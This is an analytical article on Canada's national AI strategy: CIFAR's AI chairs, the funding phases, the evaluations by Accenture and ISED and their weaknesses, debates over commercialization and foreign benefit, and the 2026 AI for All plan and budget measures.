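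Some chairs now work mainly on safety from the start. Moon, one of the two new McGill chairs, leads a laboratory that develops tests for AI-controlled robots. Aircraft and car makers have established methods for checking a whole system before anyone uses it, but AI and robotics companies have no widely adopted equivalent. Her team adapts safety engineering from the older industries and turns ethical principles into procedures that engineers can use to find and reduce possible harms. Another organization, IVADO, funds her current project on how AI regulation affects Canadian robotics.

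### What the government promised in 2026

By mid-2025 CIFAR was running out of money for new chairs. In July, CIFAR and the institutes asked the government for another $186 million to extend the program to 2036, warning that Canada would soon have "no instrument in place for additional AI talent recruitment." The government did not agree immediately. Elissa Strome of CIFAR told Hemmadi in May 2026 that all current chairs had funding until at least March 2027.

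Two weeks later, the Government of Canada promised in *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), its AI for All plan, to increase the number of chairs "from 130 to nearly 200", which matches the roughly 70 new appointments McLauchlan reported. But CIFAR had already announced 143 chairs by then, and University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* uses that number as the starting point, which makes the increase only about 55.

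The six chairs from October, about a tenth of the promised increase, are the first sign that the expansion has begun. They probably depend on the new commitment, because CIFAR had allocated all of its earlier funding in May and McGill University describes the new chairs as part of AI for All.

Progress on the safety institute is less clear. The government promised it $50 million to track emerging risks, advance technical research and evaluate AI models openly, but set no payment dates. In July the institute signed a cooperation agreement with its South Korean counterpart, according to ISED's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026). The government's largest safety commitment of the year, three times what it had promised the institute, went to Bengio's organization, LawZero. In September it announced $150 million for LawZero, with a further €100 million from Germany,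 according to Yoon's *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?* (2026).

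## Evaluations, criticisms and replies

The second phase had a budget of $443.8 million, about three and a half times that of the first. It was to last ten years instead of five, so the average yearly budget rose less, from $25 million to about $44 million.

### What the second phase pays for

CIFAR still received the largest share, but this time a large part of the money was for commercialization.

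| Recipient | Amount | Main purpose | Runs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR | $208 million | AI Chairs, research and training | 2030–31 |
| Five industry clusters | $125 million | Business projects that develop or use AI | 2025–26 |
| Vector, Mila and Amii | $60 million | Helping companies to develop and use AI | 2025–26 |
| Digital Research Alliance of Canada | $40 million | Computing for AI researchers | 2025–26 |
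| Standards Council of Canada | $8.6 million | AI standards | 2025–26 |

These amounts, from ISED's evaluation of the second phase, add up to $441.6 million. ISED does not explain the remaining $2.2 million. The institutes and the Global Innovation Clusters, formerly called superclusters, together received $185 million for commercialization, about two fifths of the total.

Hemmadi reports that in February 2020 a working group of the government's AI advisory council asked Ottawa to subsidize companies that work with researchers, to buy AI technology itself and to pay for computing. By October 2020, CIFAR's aims included turning discoveries into applications for the public and private sectors, which was not among the four goals of 2017.

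### Accenture's 2020 report

The consulting firm Accenture wrote the first assessment of the strategy. CIFAR commissioned it and shares the copyright, and Elissa Strome, who ran the strategy at CIFAR, is one of its eight listed contributors. The assessment is better read as CIFAR's case for a second phase than as an outside evaluation.

*Pan-Canadian AI Strategy Impact Assessment Report* (Chowdhury, Hakim and colleagues, 2020) credits the strategy with recruiting or keeping 80 researchers and with more than 1,200 trainees at the institutes. CIFAR and the institutes also increased their formal partnerships with companies from 52 to 177 in a year. These figures describe things the strategy paid for, so they are reasonable evidence of activity.

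Most of the larger economic claims are much weaker. Foreign direct investment in information and communication technologies grew by 50% between 2017 and 2019, but that figure covers the whole sector, not only AI. Enrolment in mathematics and computing grew by 26%, but the report's summary of key impacts dates this growth to 2015–2017, almost entirely before the strategy existed. Facebook and DeepMind announced Canadian labs within six months of the 2017 budget, more than a year before CIFAR named its first chairs.

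The report's count of AI companies also fits badly with its argument. The number in Canada nearly doubled from 258 in 2015 to 498 in 2017, before the strategy could have had much effect, and then grew by about a quarter to 626 in 2019. The slowdown may be partly an illusion, because startup databases often miss very young companies, but the boom clearly started without the strategy.

### ISED's two evaluations

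ISED evaluated CIFAR in 2022, including its work on the first phase of the strategy. According to the department's later summary, the evaluators found that the strategy had improved national coordination through the institutes, attracted and kept researchers, and encouraged work across disciplines. Accenture reached broadly the same conclusions about research and talent, but also made claims about foreign investment.

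ISED's evaluation of the second phase is much more detailed. Its cover date of January 2025 can't be right, because the evaluation covers the period up to 31 March 2025 and includes full-year figures for 2024–25. The date was probably meant to be January 2026.

The evaluators held 38 interviews: six with ISED managers, 14 with executives and board members of funded organizations, 15 with chairs and members of CIFAR's scientific advisory committee, and three with members of the strategy's program committee at CIFAR. All of these interviewees ran the strategy, advised it or received money from it. The evaluators consulted companies mainly through surveys, but only 30% of Mila's and Vector's partners and 20% of Amii's responded. Vector ran its own survey. Companies leading cluster projects responded at a higher rate, with 34 out of 61 answering.

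ISED concluded that the strategy had helped make Canada a leader in AI research and training, but that problems with commercialization, coordination and computing were holding the country back. The institutes were far ahead of their targets on most of the measures ISED tracked.

| Measure for the institutes | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active research teams | 150 | 175 in 2021–22, 360 in 2023–24 |
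| Active partnerships | 250 by March 2026 | 314 in 2021–22, 357 in 2023–24 |
| Peer-reviewed publications | 550 | 1,164 to 1,402 a year |
| Engagements with organizations | 450 by 2026 | 907 in 2024–25 |
| Partner organizations | 800 by 2026 | 713 |

Several of these targets were too easy. The institutes had already passed the targets for research teams and partnerships in 2021–22, the first year of the second phase, and could have met them without adding more of either. As with the target for students, exceeding them is weak evidence of the new money's effect.

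The results for companies are more modest. Just over half of the institutes' partners who answered the survey had developed at least one new AI product or tool after working with an institute, and a quarter had hired staff. Only 12% reported higher revenue, and 4% reported higher profit. That may be because the institutes work with companies at an early stage, and some partners told ISED they wanted more help with later stages.

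The clusters have somewhat better evidence that their funding made a difference. When ISED asked project leaders what they would have done without the funding, 38% said they would not have gone ahead, and others said they would have done less or started later. But these answers came from about a dozen companies, all of which had a reason to say the funding was essential.

It was also too early to judge the clusters, the largest part of the turn toward business. By March 2024, the end of the period for which ISED had spending data, they had spent only about $21 million of their $125 million total, compared with a planned $48 million. The companies expected their projects to create 562 jobs by 2025–26, while ISED's survey suggested that they had created about 162 so far.

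### Computing delays and coordination

The clearest failure was in computing. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which provides computing for the country's researchers, was supposed to choose three new AI systems and set the rules for sharing them by mid-2023. The initial request for information was three months late, and every other step took one to two years longer than planned. The Alliance spent nothing on the project in 2022–23 and about half of its budget the year after.

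Equipment was scarce, and there were many organizations to consult. The institutes wanted their researchers to have the machines quickly, while the Alliance and ISED wanted a process that was fair to the whole country. They also took a long time to agree on how to divide the processors. Meanwhile, large language models greatly increased the demand for computing, and in 2024 the government announced a separate $2 billion investment. By the time the original project neared completion, people involved saw it as a stopgap.

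Interviewees described a similar problem across the strategy. CIFAR coordinates research and talent but has no authority over the clusters or the computing project, and some of the organizations involved were confused about this. Coordination between the parts was mostly informal, and high staff turnover at ISED made it harder. The arrangement lets several smaller organizations specialize and spread projects around the country, but it also costs more to oversee and leads to some duplication.

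ISED made three recommendations:

- ISED should improve coordination between the parts of the strategy and with its other AI programs.
- The ISED branch that oversees the strategy should work with the Alliance to make processes and timelines clearer, and should apply the lessons to future computing projects.
- The same branch should look for ways to fund CIFAR's international work, for example on responsible AI, which CIFAR had been subsidizing from its own budget.

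All three are about management, and none would help establish whether the strategy works. The evaluators tried to separate its effects from those of other federal programs by asking people in the field, most of whom had a stake in the answer.

### Rankings, elite researchers and adoption

The most worrying figure in ISED's evaluation is Canada's declining share of the world's top 0.5% of AI researchers, whom the strategy was meant to keep. Citing the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, ISED says this share fell from 10% in 2019, when Canada ranked second to the United States, to 3% in 2022, when it ranked sixth. The group is small, so a few departures can make a visible difference.

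ISED says Canada's research capacity grew, but other countries' grew faster. That may be true of AI researchers in general, but it is hard to believe that it explains why Canada's share of elite researchers fell from 10% to 3% in three years. If Canada had kept the same number of them, the worldwide total would have had to more than triple. More likely, Canada lost some of them, or the Paulson Institute changed how it picked the group.

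Neither possibility would prove that the strategy failed, since Canada might have lost more without it. But the fall happened while CIFAR was rapidly adding chairs, and it seems to conflict with ISED's finding that the chairs program was "attracting top global talent". Many of the chairs are young professors, who may be excellent appointments without being in the top 0.5%.

The international rankings are less informative. The government wanted Canada to rank at least fourth in the G7 on the Tortoise Global AI Index, and it ranked third in both 2022–23 and 2023–24. On Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Index, the target was second place, but Canada fell to third. ISED does not say which countries it compared Canada with on the Stanford index, so the ranking may not be global.

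A change of one place on either the Stanford or the Tortoise index is weak evidence about what the strategy achieved, because both indices combine many different things. Stanford's has 42 indicators, including economic ones that a program of research grants would hardly affect. Tortoise's includes a government's commitment to AI, so Canada may get some credit just for having a strategy.

Figures for business adoption of AI are easier to interpret, but they vary a lot. ISED reports that 4.7% of Canadian firms had adopted AI as of 2024, which put Canada 28th in the OECD. The Government of Canada's AI for All cites newer Statistics Canada figures, which show that 12% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and 14.5% planned to by mid-2026. Adoption has probably risen quickly, but some of the difference may come from how the surveys defined it.

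Canada is behind on either figure. About 8% of its small and medium-sized businesses have adopted AI, compared with 18% in France and 26% in Germany. The low rate is not a fair test of the first phase, which paid for research and training. In the second phase, the institutes worked with 713 organizations, too few to change the national rate much. But the rate is evidence against the hope that excellent research would spread into Canadian business by itself. Among firms that don't use AI, 78% say they can't see how it would benefit what they sell, and funding more research chairs is unlikely to persuade them.

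### Who benefits from the research

Louis Têtu, chief executive of the Quebec software company Coveo, thinks foreign companies get too much of the return on Canada's spending. "We're the chief engineering branch of the world," he told Hemmadi in 2022. His example was Joelle Pineau of McGill, who ran Facebook's Montreal lab while holding her university post. He compared this to giving a foreign drug company first choice of the best molecules from a publicly funded medical institute.

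Garth Gibson, then head of Vector, replied that 35 of its 46 sponsors were Canadian. He thought the root of the problem was that "Canadian companies didn't know what to do with" the technology, while the largest foreign ones did. He cited TD Bank's 2018 purchase of the Toronto startup Layer 6 as an example of what Canadian companies should be doing. Cam Linke of Amii also thought large Canadian companies could spend more on research, and said most students of the well-known professors go on to work locally.

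Richard Sutton, who was spending most of his time at DeepMind, said that its 25 researchers in Edmonton were part of the local tax base and that "Canada's got an amazing deal". He also said that the University of Alberta's core AI faculty had grown from about 10 members to 35 in five years. Strome answered that the researchers publish their work, so anyone can profit from it.

Têtu is right that much of the commercial value went abroad, but stopping professors from working for foreign companies would probably have made things worse, because some would have left the universities altogether and their students would have lost them as teachers. Gibson's explanation is more convincing, though it also weakens Strome's. Open publication most helps the companies best able to use the results, and in 2017 few of those were Canadian. Sutton's point about taxes no longer applied after DeepMind closed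 its Edmonton office, but his point about the university has held up better.

Accenture had counted the same foreign labs among the strategy's successes. That judgment fits the strategy's 2017 goal, because the labs gave researchers a reason to stay in Canada, but they did little to advance the later goal of building Canadian companies.

Jim Hinton, a Canadian intellectual property lawyer, argues that foreign companies end up owning too many of the patents that come from publicly supported AI research. Vector's policy of owning whatever is created there only partly addresses this, because some of its researchers also work for companies and may invent things elsewhere.

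Later data from ISED's survey of the chairs show that 23% had been granted patents and 11% had licensed their intellectual property, and that 68% of what the chairs created was successfully filed abroad. Filing abroad is normal for any invention with an international market and does not mean that a foreign company owns it. Settling the dispute would require tracing the current owner of each patent, including those that companies filed for work by professors on their payroll. ISED did not do this, but it reported that many Canadian AI firms sell their intellectual property or move abroad.

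By 2025 the strategy's own leaders were making part of this argument. When CIFAR and the institutes asked for another $434 million, they warned that competition for talent and poor commercialization had led researchers, ideas and potential companies "to migrate abroad", according to The Logic. Unlike Têtu, they concluded that the strategy needed more money.

Ana Brandusescu, a researcher on AI governance, argues that public funding for AI in Canada is concentrated among too few recipients and that accountability for it is weak. The second phase brought in more organizations, but almost all of its money still goes through CIFAR, three institutes and five clusters, which choose whom to support.

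ISED's evaluation comes closest to an official reply. It found that funded organizations had largely met their reporting requirements and that the institutes got about half of their revenue from non-federal sources. Administrative costs were mostly within limits, though three of the five clusters exceeded their 10% allowance, which ISED attributed partly to start-up costs. These findings are reassuring about financial management and reporting, but they don't answer the broader objection, because accountability also means letting people outside the program question its priorities, and ISED interviewed hardly any of them.

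### AI for All and the 2026 budget

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched the AI for All plan on 4 June 2026, after a consultation that drew more than 11,000 submissions. It keeps CIFAR, the chairs and the three institutes. Robert Asselin, who heads a group of 15 research universities, told University Affairs that the plan "doubles down on what has made Canada an AI leader".

Most of the new money is for other things. Riehl (2026), in *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending*, gives the total. The largest items are:

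- $700 million to help smaller companies pay for computing;
- $500 million for regional programs that help businesses adopt and sell AI;
- $500 million for a Canadian Tech Growth Fund, which can take equity stakes in AI companies;
- $200 million for AI projects in health care.

The institutes' $130 million for commercialization is about 6% of the total. Between 2017 and 2026, AI policy changed from a research program with some hopes for business to an industrial policy that included research. The government now accepts much of Têtu's diagnosis, and says in the plan that nearly 70% of Canadian-led startups end up with their headquarters abroad.

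The plan's main target is for 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12%. That is ambitious but not absurd, since AI tools are becoming cheaper and easier to use everywhere. For the same reason, reaching the target would not show that the plan had worked. Comparing Canada's adoption rate with those of similar countries would be more useful.

The plan is weaker on regulation and coordination. Riehl found few details on privacy law or on how the government would regulate AI. The plan's closest response to ISED's first recommendation is a promise to review innovation programs and align them better.

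The government followed up on several of these promises in its budget of 5 November. AI for All had said that the Department of Finance would look for ways to encourage people to reinvest gains from technology companies in AI startups. The budget proposes to let investors defer tax for up to five years in some cases if they reinvest in Canadian small businesses, whether or not these work on AI. According to *Tech CEOs and investors get big tax breaks in a Liberal budget* (McIntyre, 2026), this measure and a new exemption for entrepreneurs who sell their companies would together cost $715 million over five years.

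The government also promised to help Canadian AI companies get access to 500 megawatts of computing capacity in Canada. BetaKit's *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026) reports that the country now has about 300 megawatts of AI data centre capacity. The government would guarantee that data centre developers can sell their capacity, so that they are willing to deal with small companies as well as large foreign ones. It would not necessarily build anything itself, and it has not yet settled the details.

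There was also $1 billion for the government's own use of AI, according to Pringle (2026) in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service*. NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre of Canada's technology* (2026) also mentions funding for digital regulation and AI governance, two of the less developed parts of the June plan.

Nichols (2026) reports in *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs under AI Compute Access Fund* that Evan Solomon announced the fund's next phase on 26 November. The fund, now worth $1 billion, will cover 80% of a company's computing costs if it buys from a "sovereign" provider. A sovereign provider is one owned, operated and governed in Canada. The limit is 50% for other eligible providers based in the country, according to Faisal (2026) in *Canada Pours Another $700 Million Into AI Compute*.

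It is less clear whether the budget funded the parts of AI for All that continue the original strategy. At the launch, the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) promised investments in the chairs program, but the plan gives no amount, and the measures that drew attention in November were for computing, taxes and the public service. CIFAR's October appointments suggest that some new money had already arrived, but the question is still fairly urgent because the existing chairs are assured of funding only until March 2027.
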